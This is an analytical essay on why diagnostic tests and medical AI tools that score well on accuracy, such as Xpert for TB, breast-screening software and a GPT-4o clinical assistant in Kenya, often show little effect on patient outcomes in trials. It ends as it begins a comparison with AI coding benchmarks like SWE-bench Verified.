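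In 2006 Keeler and colleagues estimated that a rapid test with 89% sensitivity and 99% specificity, available in clinics and hospitals, would prevent some 200,000 deaths a year, or about 10% of all TB deaths. They used a decision model, which adds up patients' outcomes across each possible test result and treatment choice. WHO endorsed the Xpert test in December 2010. In 2016 alone, public health services in 130 countries bought 6.9 million cartridges for it.

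### What the pooled trials found

*Effect of Xpert MTB/RIF on clinical outcomes in routine care settings* (Di Tanna, Khaki and colleagues, 2019) pooled the records of 8,567 adult outpatients from five randomised trials in Africa and Brazil. Three of the trials recorded deaths over six months. In the Xpert groups, 182 of 4,050 people died (4.5%), compared with 217 of 4,093 in the microscopy groups (5.3%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.14). The best estimate is 12% fewer deaths with Xpert, but the data are compatible with anything from 32% fewer to 14% more.

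These results don't refute Keeler and colleagues' forecast of a 10% fall in TB deaths, because the trials counted deaths from all causes among everyone tested, most of whom did not have TB. If TB caused half of those deaths, a 10% fall in TB deaths would reduce the total by only 5%. A clinic test can't help people who never reach a clinic, so TB deaths among those who do would have to fall by somewhat more than 10% to match the forecast, but the trials could easily have missed a fall of that size too.

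The results on treatment give more reason to doubt the forecast. The median time to treatment was four days with Xpert and five with microscopy, and the pooled hazard ratio was 1.00 (0.75 to 1.32). Xpert also did not increase the share of people treated. A TB test saves lives mainly by getting people onto TB drugs, so if it doesn't get more people treated, or get them treated sooner, there is little reason to expect a large fall in deaths. It could still help if more of the people treated actually had TB.

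### Treatment without a positive test

*Impact of Xpert MTB/RIF Testing on Tuberculosis Management and Outcomes* (Yoon, Cattamanchi and colleagues, 2012) shows how a more accurate test can change little. The study enrolled 477 patients with a cough at Mulago Hospital in Kampala, Uganda, three quarters of whom had HIV. In the first phase, the researchers withheld Xpert results from the doctors, who relied on microscopy. In the second phase, the doctors received the Xpert results the same day.

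Xpert found 79% of culture-confirmed cases, while microscopy found about 66%. But doctors in the first phase were already treating some of the patients microscopy missed.

| Why people with confirmed TB started treatment | Microscopy only | With Xpert results |
|---|---|---|
| Positive rapid test | 60% | 71% |
| Doctor's judgement | 15% | 7% |
| Later culture result | 6% | 7% |
| Never treated | 19% | 15% |

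The share treated because of a rapid test rose by 11 percentage points, but the share treated empirically fell by eight. As a result, the share treated before leaving hospital rose only from 75% to 78%. Among patients with confirmed TB, 17% died within two months in the first phase and 14% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients in the second phase were also more seriously ill on arrival, which may have hidden some benefit.

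The effect is easy to calculate. If a test has sensitivity $s$, and doctors empirically treat a share $e$ of the people with TB whom it misses, the share of people with TB who get treatment is

$$s + (1 - s)e$$

Suppose 1,000 people with a cough visit a clinic and 200 of them have TB. Microscopy finds 65% of the cases and Xpert finds 80%, and everyone with a positive test starts treatment.

| Empirical treatment of missed cases | Treated with microscopy | Treated with Xpert | Gain |
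|---|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | 160 | 30 |
| Half with either test | 165 | 180 | 15 |
| Half with microscopy, a quarter with Xpert | 165 | 170 | 5 |
| Half with microscopy, none with Xpert | 165 | 160 | −5 |

If doctors treat half of the missed cases whichever test they use, the gain halves. It shrinks further if they trust a negative Xpert result more than a negative microscopy result, and in the last row the more accurate test leads to fewer people being treated. The third row is the closest to what happened in Kampala. Among people with TB there who had not started treatment based on a rapid test, doctors empirically treated 15 of every 40 in the first phase and 7 of every 29 in the second.

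Suppose treatment lowers a patient's risk of death by 15 percentage points, and 50 of the 1,000 people would die if tested with microscopy. Treating 30 more people would prevent 4.5 deaths, and a trial would need about 35,000 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Treating only five more would prevent less than one death, and the trial would need over a million people per group. These estimates are probably optimistic, because doctors are most likely to treat the sickest patients without a positive test, so the extra people treated because of a better test may have a lower risk of death than average.

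XTEND, a large South African trial, seems to fall near the last row of the table. *Variation in the observed effect of Xpert MTB/RIF testing for tuberculosis* (Ochodo, Kalema and colleagues, 2020) reports 200 positive tests in the trial's Xpert group and 174 in its microscopy group. After early losses, about 166 and 148 of these people started treatment. Di Tanna and colleagues could analyse 520 treated patients, 240 in the Xpert group and 280 in the microscopy group. Clinicians therefore seem to have treated about 74 people without a positive result in the Xpert group and 132 in the microscopy group. These figures are rough because they combine two analyses, and many of the 132 may not have had TB.

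In TB-NEAT, a trial in four African countries, clinicians empirically treated 17% of the people tested with Xpert and 26% of those tested with microscopy, but the total share treated was about the same. If Xpert spared people without TB six months of unnecessary drugs, they benefited, but a count of deaths would hardly show it.

Empirical treatment is also one reason $u$, the share of treated people who would otherwise have gone without timely treatment, can be low in the pathway formula. This affects CAD mainly in triage, because doctors rarely give TB drugs on their own judgement to people who feel well. A low CAD score could also discourage a doctor from treating someone whose TB the software missed.

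### Late results, lost patients and better care than usual

The Xpert machine gives a result in about two hours, but most of the trials ran it in a central laboratory, so samples had to be sent there and results sent back. Some patients had left by the time their result arrived. In XTEND, 17% of people with a positive Xpert result were lost before treatment, compared with 15% of those with a positive microscopy result. Of the 26 extra positive results from Xpert, only about 18 led to treatment.

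Some patients also drop out after they start treatment. In a Brazilian trial, 14 laboratories switched from microscopy to Xpert in random order. *Impact on Patients’ Treatment Outcomes of XpertMTB/RIF Implementation* (Trajman, Durovni and colleagues, 2015) reports that 16% of patients dropped out with either test, and the share treated successfully barely changed (70% with Xpert, 68% with microscopy). The researchers had hoped that a laboratory-confirmed diagnosis would make patients more willing to finish their treatment.

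CAD has the same weakness, since reading an X-ray quickly doesn't help if the sputum sample then spends three days on the road.

The way researchers ran the trials may also have hidden some of Xpert's benefit. All eight studies in Ochodo and colleagues' review used laboratories with high quality standards, and several added chest X-rays or cultures that ordinary clinics in the area didn't offer. XTEND excluded people from remote places, gave participants phone credit to stay in contact, and visited those who didn't respond. All this helps patients in the microscopy group too, including some whom a normal clinic would have missed or lost, leaving less for Xpert to improve.

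Ochodo and colleagues recommend trials that interfere less with normal care, but they acknowledge a drawback. In a clinic with no drugs or no way to contact patients, even a perfect test would save few people. A trial there would show what the test does in that clinic, but could badly understate what it would do in a better one. A trial of CAD in well-staffed clinics could understate the benefit of earlier detection and overstate how reliably a flagged person gets treated.

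### Were the trials too small?

Defenders of Xpert can reasonably reply that the trials were too small to settle the question. Di Tanna and colleagues calculate that a 90% chance of detecting a 12% reduction in deaths, from 8% to about 7%, would require 16,064 people per group. Only about 5% of the people in the pooled trials died, and at that rate it would take about 25,000 per group, compared with the roughly 4,000 per group in the pooled analysis.

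Defenders can also note that all eight studies in the review by Ochodo and colleagues pointed towards 6% to 40% fewer deaths with Xpert.

| Study | Who was tested | Deaths with Xpert | Deaths in comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| XTEND, South Africa | Outpatients | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| Khayelitsha, South Africa | Outpatients | 3.4% | 3.8% |
| TB-NEAT, four African countries | Outpatients | 7.8% | 8.3% |
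| Harare, Zimbabwe | People starting HIV drugs | 6% | 10% |
| Rural Malawi | People newly diagnosed with HIV | 6.7 per 100 person-years | 8.6 per 100 person-years |
| Cape Town | Intensive-care patients | 32% | 42% |
| Kampala | Hospital patients | 17% | 17% |
| Brazil | People treated for TB | 2.3% (TB deaths only) | 3.8% (TB deaths only) |

If Xpert had no effect, all eight studies would favour it by chance only about once in 256 times, but two of the eight favour it only in some analyses. The XTEND researchers found 10% more deaths with Xpert after adjusting for differences between the groups, though with a wide interval. In Kampala, two-month mortality among all patients was the same in both phases according to Yoon and colleagues' own figures, which the table uses. Ochodo and colleagues calculated a 10% reduction there using a different count. Without those two studies, six of the eight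 favour Xpert, and at least six would do so by chance about one time in seven.

The Brazilian result is also hard to interpret because it covers only people who started treatment. Suppose a clinic treats 100 people and five die. If a more sensitive test adds 30 people with mild TB, none of whom would have died, the death rate falls from 5% to 3.8% even though no lives have been saved. Trajman and colleagues suggest that the patients diagnosed with Xpert had less advanced disease. Di Tanna and colleagues found a 33% lower death rate among treated patients across all five trials, but they consider it only a hypothesis for a similar reason.

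I still think a modest reduction in deaths is more likely than none, since the pooled estimate is a reduction and Xpert finds more cases. But these trials can't show whether the reduction is 2% or 20%, and that difference matters a lot in deciding if a test is worth its cost.

An effect on deaths will be even harder to detect in CAD trials, because CAD comes a step before Xpert. But the Xpert trials compared two tests in people who were already getting tested, and CAD could benefit each person with TB more where it reaches people who would otherwise have had no test.

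### Xpert with support for the whole process

The XPEL-TB trial in Uganda combined a more accurate test with changes meant to reduce delays and losses. Researchers randomly assigned ten community health centres to have an Xpert machine on site. Staff there also reorganised their work so that patients could be diagnosed and start treatment on the same day, and received regular feedback on their performance. Ten other centres continued with microscopy and sent samples from selected patients elsewhere for Xpert testing.

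The package worked much better than Xpert had in the earlier trials. With it, 56% more people started treatment for confirmed TB within 14 days than in routine care (95% confidence interval 21% to 101%). This figure probably overstates the total gain in treatment, because some of the extra confirmed patients might have received empirical treatment in routine care.

Katamba, Mochizuki and colleagues then traced 8,413 of the trial's participants to find out who had died (*Impact of a multicomponent strategy including decentralized molecular testing for tuberculosis*, 2024). There were 145 deaths with the package (3.8 per 100 person-years) and 154 in routine care (4.9 per 100 person-years). The adjusted rate ratio was 0.77 (0.47 to 1.28), so the best estimate is a 23% lower death rate, but the range again includes no effect.

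XPEL-TB included a similar number of people to the pooled trials, but its interval is wider because it randomised 20 health centres rather than individuals, and death rates varied a lot between centres. Katamba and colleagues cite a 2021 Cochrane review that pooled earlier studies and found a ratio of 0.89 (0.75 to 1.05). Combining that ratio with XPEL-TB's gives roughly 0.88 (0.75 to 1.03), so even the largest single trial hardly changes the overall estimate.

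The results by HIV status are a good reason to be careful with subgroups. In Di Tanna and colleagues' analysis, people with HIV had a 24% lower death rate with Xpert, which made sense because TB kills them faster. In XPEL-TB, the death rate with the package was 10% higher among people with HIV and 50% lower among those without it. Katamba and colleagues' explanation, that people without HIV may have had less contact with health services before they fell ill, is also plausible. Since the two results conflict, I wouldn't use either to decide who should get the test.

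Katamba and colleagues conclude that future trials in outpatients should focus on finding and treating TB rather than on deaths. This is reasonable, because TB drugs work and trials large enough to measure deaths are rarely affordable. But such trials should count everyone with TB who starts treatment, including those treated on a doctor's judgment without a positive test. Otherwise, a test will appear to increase treatment even if it only confirms TB in people whom doctors would have treated anyway.

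Broger, Marx and colleagues (2024) argue that better accuracy alone won't close the gap in TB diagnosis, and propose judging tests by their diagnostic yield, the share of all people with TB whom a test detects. This can change which test ranks best. If 60% of people with TB can produce sputum, a sputum test with 90% sensitivity detects 54% of cases. A tongue swab test with 75% sensitivity detects 75% of cases if everyone can give a swab.

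Researchers tested such a swab on almost 1,400 people with TB symptoms in seven countries, according to OPB's *Long a dream, it's now real* (2026). The new test met WHO's accuracy targets with either sputum or a swab, and costs $3 to $4 per test. WHO recommended it in March 2026. Its low price and easier sampling could remove some of the obstacles Xpert faced. But like the early studies of Xpert, this study measured accuracy and ease of use.

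### When screening lowers TB in a whole community

Trials in clinics can't measure one of the main benefits of finding TB early, which is that treated patients stop infecting others. Measuring that requires screening whole communities and then checking how much TB remains.

The strongest evidence comes from ACT3, a trial in Ca Mau Province, Viet Nam (Marks et al., 2019). Once a year for three years, staff went house to house, asked every adult for sputum whether or not they felt ill, and tested the samples with Xpert. About 42% of the roughly 51,000 adults produced a sample in an average year. In the fourth year, 126 people per 100,000 had TB in the screened communities, compared with 226 in communities without screening, a reduction of 44% (95% confidence interval 22% to 60%).

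The comparison group was important because prevalence was falling even without screening. Prevalence in the screened communities had been 389 per 100,000 in the first year, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a 68% fall and overstated the effect of screening.

ACT3's effect on infection is less certain. A planned analysis of young children found no reduction, but a later analysis of a wider age range found that infections had halved.

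Horsburgh, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of community-wide screening to break the chain of TB transmission*, compared ACT3 with seven other programmes. For each, they divided the number of people diagnosed during the programme, including those diagnosed in ordinary clinics, by the number who had TB when it started. The result can exceed 100% because people continue to develop TB during the programme.

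| Programme | Who was screened | Cases found, relative to cases at the start | Fall in TB prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolín, Czechoslovakia | Everyone, by X-ray | 252% | 59% |
| DETECTB, Zimbabwe | People with a long-lasting cough | 211% | 41% |
| ACT3, Viet Nam | Everyone who could produce sputum | 204% | 44% |
| Dongchuan, China | People with symptoms or at high risk, by X-ray | 130% | 58% |
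| Blantyre, Malawi | People with a long-lasting cough | 124% | About 80% |
| ZAMSTAR, Zambia and South Africa | People who came to give sputum | 83% | None detected |
| SEARCH, Kenya and Uganda | People with symptoms | 72% | None detected |
| PopART, Zambia and South Africa | People with symptoms or a TB patient at home | 69% | None detected |

The five programmes that found more cases than existed at the start all reported a fall in TB, and the three that found fewer did not. SEARCH did report fewer new infections, and less TB among people with HIV, but it also expanded HIV treatment. ZAMSTAR relied mainly on microscopy and on people coming to collection points. *Community-Wide Active Case Finding for Tuberculosis* reports that ZAMSTAR's screening accounted for only a quarter of the microscopy-positive cases reported in the communities it served.

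The pattern is plausible, but eight programmes are too few to establish a threshold, and the study designs make the pattern more likely to appear. The falls in Kolín, Zimbabwe and Blantyre come from before-and-after comparisons, in which a general decline can look like an effect of screening. Of the five programmes with unscreened or less intensively screened comparison communities, only ACT3 and Dongchuan reduced prevalence. The Dongchuan study was also very small, with about 29 people with TB at the start and 12 at the end.

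ACT3 isn't direct evidence for CAD, because it used sputum rather than X-rays to decide who might have TB. CAD could make a similar programme cheaper. If the software had flagged 9% to 30% of people, as it did in TB TRIAGE+, ACT3 would have needed roughly 5,000 to 16,000 Xpert tests a year instead of about 22,000, but also up to 51,000 X-rays.

The Kolín programme's method was closer to screening with CAD. In the early 1960s, its staff X-rayed about 95% of people over 14 twice and took samples from those with suspicious images. They found 97 new cases in the first round and 41 in the second. The programme had enough people to read all those X-rays, a task CAD could now do.

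Screening more people, and screening them repeatedly, probably matters more in such programmes than a few points of sensitivity. Software that misses a case one year may detect it the next, when the disease is easier to see, but it can't detect TB in anyone who never has an X-ray. At Delhi's estimated prevalence, about 13,700 people in the slum clusters served by its screening camps had TB, and the camps found only about 6% of them. The share would be higher if it included cases diagnosed in ordinary clinics, but screening on this scale is unlikely to noticeably reduce TB in the area, however accurate the software is.

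Every programme in Horsburgh and colleagues' review ran at least two rounds of screening, but the Guangxi trial of screening with CAD has only one. If that trial finds no reduction in TB, too little screening will be at least as likely an explanation as poor software.

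## Whether other medical AI has improved care in randomised trials

Trials in breast screening, heart disease and primary care suggest that the gap between accuracy and benefit is not limited to TB, an unusual setting with few radiologists and many steps between an X-ray and treatment. In those trials, some AI tools found more disease or saved doctors a lot of work, and one was followed by fewer deaths, but others that had performed well in tests changed little for patients.

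### Two generations of breast screening software

American radiologists adopted an earlier kind of computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on mammograms, long before anyone knew whether it helped. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* reports that the US regulator first approved it in 1998, the public insurer Medicare was paying for it by 2002, and radiologists used it on 74% of mammograms in 2008.

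The results in ordinary clinics were disappointing. In a 2007 study of mammograms from 1998 to 2002, Fenton and colleagues found that radiologists were less accurate overall when they used the software. In a further study in 2011, radiologists using it called back more healthy women for tests but did not find a larger share of the cancers, and the invasive tumours they found were no smaller or less advanced.

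*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and Buist, 2015) compared 495,818 mammograms read with detection software and 129,807 read without it. According to The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography*, sensitivity, specificity and the detection rate for invasive cancer did not differ. Radiologists using the software did find more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. Some of these cases would never have become dangerous, so finding more of them isn't clearly a benefit.

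None of these studies was randomised, and clinics that bought the software may have differed from those that didn't. But a large benefit would probably have shown up in 625,000 mammograms. One likely reason it didn't is low prevalence, as in TB screening. Fewer than 10 women in 1,000 have cancer, so nearly all the software's marks are false alarms. Radiologists either recall healthy women because of these marks or learn to ignore them and get no benefit from the software.

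The Swedish MASAI trial tested modern software in a different role. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial, software scored the mammograms of about 53,000 women from 1 to 10. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that one radiologist read images scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas. A similar number of women had the usual two readers without AI.

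The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The table combines them with counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

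| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that their reading work fell by 44%. The reduction in work is the most certain benefit, because it follows directly from having one radiologist read most images.

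The interval-cancer ratio of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial did not establish the 12% reduction that news reports attributed to AI. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, meaning that it led to less than 20% more interval cancers. It narrowly met that standard, since the data are compatible with an increase of up to 18%, or about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened. A trial would need about 590,000 women per group, 11 times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a true 12% reduction.

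The rise in sensitivity also overstates the benefit of AI. Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards. The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total, even though random assignment should have put similar numbers in each group. Chance could explain some of the difference, but most of the extra cancers were probably ones that, without AI, would have been found only at a later screening round or never.

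Finding more slow-growing cancers raises measured sensitivity even if it doesn't reduce the number of cancers missed. If radiologists had found 65 more of them and interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would have risen from 73.8% to 77.9%, more than half of the observed increase. Finding a slow-growing cancer two years early may save a woman's life or may lead to surgery she didn't need, and MASAI can't show which is more common. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* notes that the researchers did not evaluate long-term outcomes or cost-effectiveness.

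Better software probably explains part of the better result. Modern programs learn what cancer looks like from large numbers of images, while the older ones relied more on features that engineers had chosen by hand. But the workflow also changed. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the older software gave that radiologist more to check. In Sweden, the new software removed the second reading for most images and kept it for the riskiest. An American clinic using the software from Sweden couldn't expect the same fall in workload, because it would have no second reading to remove.

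The two sets of studies also had different aims. Lehman and colleagues looked for an improvement in accuracy and found none, whereas the MASAI researchers needed only to show similar results with less work. The EVALUATE trial of TB screening in Viet Nam resembles MASAI in this respect, because its software also means that radiologists don't have to read the clearest images.

### An AI stethoscope that doctors rarely used

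The AI stethoscope in the British TRICORDER trial worked only when a doctor used it, whereas the software in MASAI scored every image in its group. The stethoscope's algorithms look for heart failure, irregular heart rhythms and valve disease. In an American study of 2,960 adults described in *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection*, such a stethoscope had an AUC of 0.85 for detecting a weak heartbeat.

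The researchers randomly assigned 205 general practices to receive the stethoscopes or to carry on as usual. Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that 96 practices with 701,933 patients got the device and 109 practices with 851,242 patients did not. Doctors used it at their own discretion, according to the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*.

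Medcalf reports in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* that practices performed nearly 13,000 examinations with the device over 12 months. Each practice averaged about 135 examinations, or two to three a week, covering at most 2% of registered patients. Use fell over time in some practices because the device added steps to consultations and didn't connect well with electronic records.

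Across all practices, doctors with the stethoscopes did not diagnose more heart failure than doctors in the other practices (adjusted rate ratio 0.94, 95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). The other main outcome, the share of heart failure diagnosed in hospital rather than in the community, did not differ either.

The researchers also compared patients examined with the device against similar patients in the other practices. Those examined with the device had 2.33 times as many diagnoses of heart failure (1.28 to 4.26), 3.45 times as many of atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, and 1.92 times as many of valve disease. The biostatistician Thomas Lumley points out in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026) that the BBC and the Guardian reported a success in August 2025 based on this comparison. The trial had finished by then, but the result for all practices came out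 only months later, with the full paper.

The comparison of examined patients isn't randomised, because the researchers randomised practices and doctors chose which patients to examine. A doctor might use a device that does nothing on 20 breathless patients, four of whom have heart failure that ordinary tests would have found anyway. Their diagnosis rate would be 20%. If patients of the same age and sex in another practice, most of whom came in with a sore knee or a rash, had a rate of 2%, the device would appear to increase diagnoses tenfold.

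Researchers can match patients on recorded details such as age and blood pressure, but the records seldom show why the doctor used the stethoscope. This comparison also left out about half of the examined patients, because the researchers couldn't link enough of their data.

The result for all practices gives a rough check on the figure of 2.33. If the 2% of patients who were examined had average risk, more than doubling their diagnoses would raise the total by only about 2.5%, which the trial could easily have missed. But a reader commenting on Lumley's post quotes the paper as saying that examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease. If their risk was five times the average, the total should have risen by about 12%, or by 6% if the typical examination came halfway through the year. The upper end of the interval for all practices is a 2% rise. Low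 use explains much of the disappointing result, but examinations probably also increased diagnoses by a factor of less than 2.33.

Other trials of AI for heart disease have gone better. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a trial of 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients, in which only some teams received AI readings of electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Doctors with the AI readings diagnosed a weak heartbeat in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% in usual care, without ordering significantly more heart ultrasounds. In a Nigerian trial, an AI stethoscope doubled detection of pregnancy-related heart disease.

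An advantage of electrocardiograms is that software can read recordings the clinic has already made, so nobody has to remember to use a new device. But the main result in both trials was the number of diagnoses, so the trials don't show how much patients benefited from being diagnosed.

### When members of the public ask a chatbot

People can use an AI tool and still not get the information they need from it. In 2025, Bean and colleagues released a randomised study in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do, such as stay at home or call an ambulance. Some could ask one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the others used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

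| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the comparison group on either question, even though the models alone nearly always named a relevant condition. There was therefore no uplift, a common term for the gain people get from an AI system over their usual tools.

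People often didn't give the models the details they needed, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two thirds of the conversations. People then gave a relevant condition in about a third of their final answers. They left out roughly half of the useful suggestions, often because these came mixed with wrong ones and people couldn't tell which to believe. A TB programme has a similar problem when the software flags the right person but the result never leads to treatment.

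Test questions usually skip this step. Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, classified 18,707 consumer health questions from six public benchmarks and found that 92% consisted of a single message. A model that answers a complete question well may still be poor at noticing that a real user has left something out. (Only 25 of the questions concerned TB.)

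The study has two limitations. The participants weren't ill, so they couldn't answer a follow-up question by checking how they felt, and they had less reason to persist than someone in pain. All three models also date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, which would recover some of the information lost at the start of a conversation. Only another study with real users can show whether they also help people choose between several plausible answers.

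### Language models in Kenyan clinics

Clinicians should be better than the public at giving a model the right facts and judging its answers. The best evidence on whether this advantage helps patients comes from Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and an internship rather than a medical degree. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green, yellow or red signal, and the officer has to acknowledge a red one before continuing.

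Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes, without knowing who had the tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. About a week later, 3.8% of these clinicians' patients said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. That difference could easily be chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

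The paper's figures imply that reviewers saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet roughly 96% of the patients reached by phone felt better within about a week. Two reviewers of the same visit often disagreed on whether it contained an error. Either most of the errors made no difference to short-term recovery, or the reviewers were strict. In both cases, even a large fall in errors could make little visible difference to how patients feel.

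Patients' reports can be misleading too. Patients given medicines that the reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients are more satisfied when they get the medicine they expected, whether or not they needed it.

Giving clinicians the tool wasn't enough to change what they did. In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the warnings. Penda then coached its staff, appointed colleagues to promote the tool and showed clinicians how they ranked. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red warning fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors fell by 4% in the early period and by 13% after the coaching began.

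One case shows how much can depend on whether warnings reach the clinician. An infant arrived with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red warnings to reassess the child's breathing and give oxygen. The infant died. It is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings, because the system did not yet display them reliably.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later, larger randomised trial of outcomes, with 9,691 patients and 103 clinical officers, between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

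| | With AI Consult | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Hospital admission or death | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

Michigan Public (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures with the tool, which was not statistically significant. This figure comes from an odds ratio of 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. The unadjusted share of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

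Adjustment can reverse a result when the groups are unevenly spread across clinics. Suppose the tool lowers failures from 3% to 2.5% in a busy clinic and from 1% to 0.8% in a quiet one. If three quarters of the AI group attend the busy clinic and three quarters of the comparison group attend the quiet one, the overall failure rates are 2.1% with the tool and 1.5% without it, even though it helped in both places. The groups at Penda were also unevenly spread. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is therefore the better guide, but it deserves less confidence because adjustment changed the direction of the result.

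Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is an ambitious target for a tool that gives advice. With the same allowance for differences between clinicians, a trial would need roughly 40,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a 23% fall. They estimated that a trial measuring hospital admissions and deaths would need more than 100,000. PROSPECT, the trial of CAD in Malawi, was also too small.

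The notes did improve. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits and more often judged the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool (odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). However, officers could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the panel may partly have been grading GPT-4o's writing. The researchers also checked specific decisions and found no improvement in antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescriptions or treatment of high blood pressure. Some of these groups were small, so a modest improvement is still possible.

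The tool cost $0.04 per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about $0.15. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison in advance, and it leaves out the cost of building and running the system. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston says that many primary care patients have illnesses that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning might change outcomes only slightly.

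The panel rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red warnings from GPT-4o as safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed only 20% of them and partly followed another 57%. Getting officers to act on the good warnings could affect several times as many patients as correcting the other 8%. GPT-4o was already an old model when the trial's results came out in 2026, and a newer one might do better, including by detecting problems that GPT-4o missed altogether, which a review of its warnings can't reveal.

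*Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) argues that developers should train and judge medical AI on what happens to patients after treatment, rather than on diagnoses and expert opinion. The Penda trial shows how hard that is where serious outcomes are rare, but it is easier in hospitals. In 2024 Lin and colleagues reported a randomised trial of nearly 16,000 hospital patients in Taiwan, in which software read electrocardiograms and alerted doctors to patients at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients had died in the group with alerts and 4.3% in the group without (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). This is a gain in survival rather than in accuracy, though the interval only just excludes no effect, so the result needs repeating. The software identified patients in immediate danger, and the alert went straight to a doctor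 who could act on it.

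## What capability benchmarks say about useful work

Companies publish benchmark scores for general-purpose AI systems much as makers of CAD publish accuracy figures, and their customers face a similar gap between score and benefit. For AI that writes software, the steps correspond roughly to those in TB screening:

| | TB screening | AI that writes software |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Sensitivity and specificity | Share of benchmark problems solved |
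| Workflow | Attendance, sputum tests, follow-up | Choosing tasks, checking and fixing the code, adding it to the product |
| Benefit | People with TB recover sooner or live longer | Working software that is worth more than it cost |

In psychological testing, construct validity is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and predictive validity is how well its scores predict the later outcome of interest. MedSigLIP did well at telling TB patients from healthy people, but that comparison may lack construct validity, because the model may have been detecting illness in general. A test can also have construct validity but little predictive validity. For example, Xpert's sensitivity figures did measure how well it finds TB, but they were a poor guide to how many more people clinics would treat.

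The comparison with TB has limits. Accuracy studies of CAD use X-rays of real patients, often from the kind of place that would buy the software, and test performance on one question with a definite answer. A benchmark may consist of puzzles that no customer needs solved, which makes its score weaker evidence about use. On the other hand, CAD can only send a patient on to the next step, while an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself using tools such as a code editor, may do the whole job. In that case no user can misread a good answer, as people did in Bean and colleagues' chatbot study, but there may also be nobody to catch the agent's mistakes.

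### Faults in two coding benchmarks

From August 2024, AI companies widely used SWE-bench Verified to measure how well their models write software. It has 500 problems, each based on an issue reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the issue was fixed, and has to write its own fix. It passes if all the hidden tests succeed.

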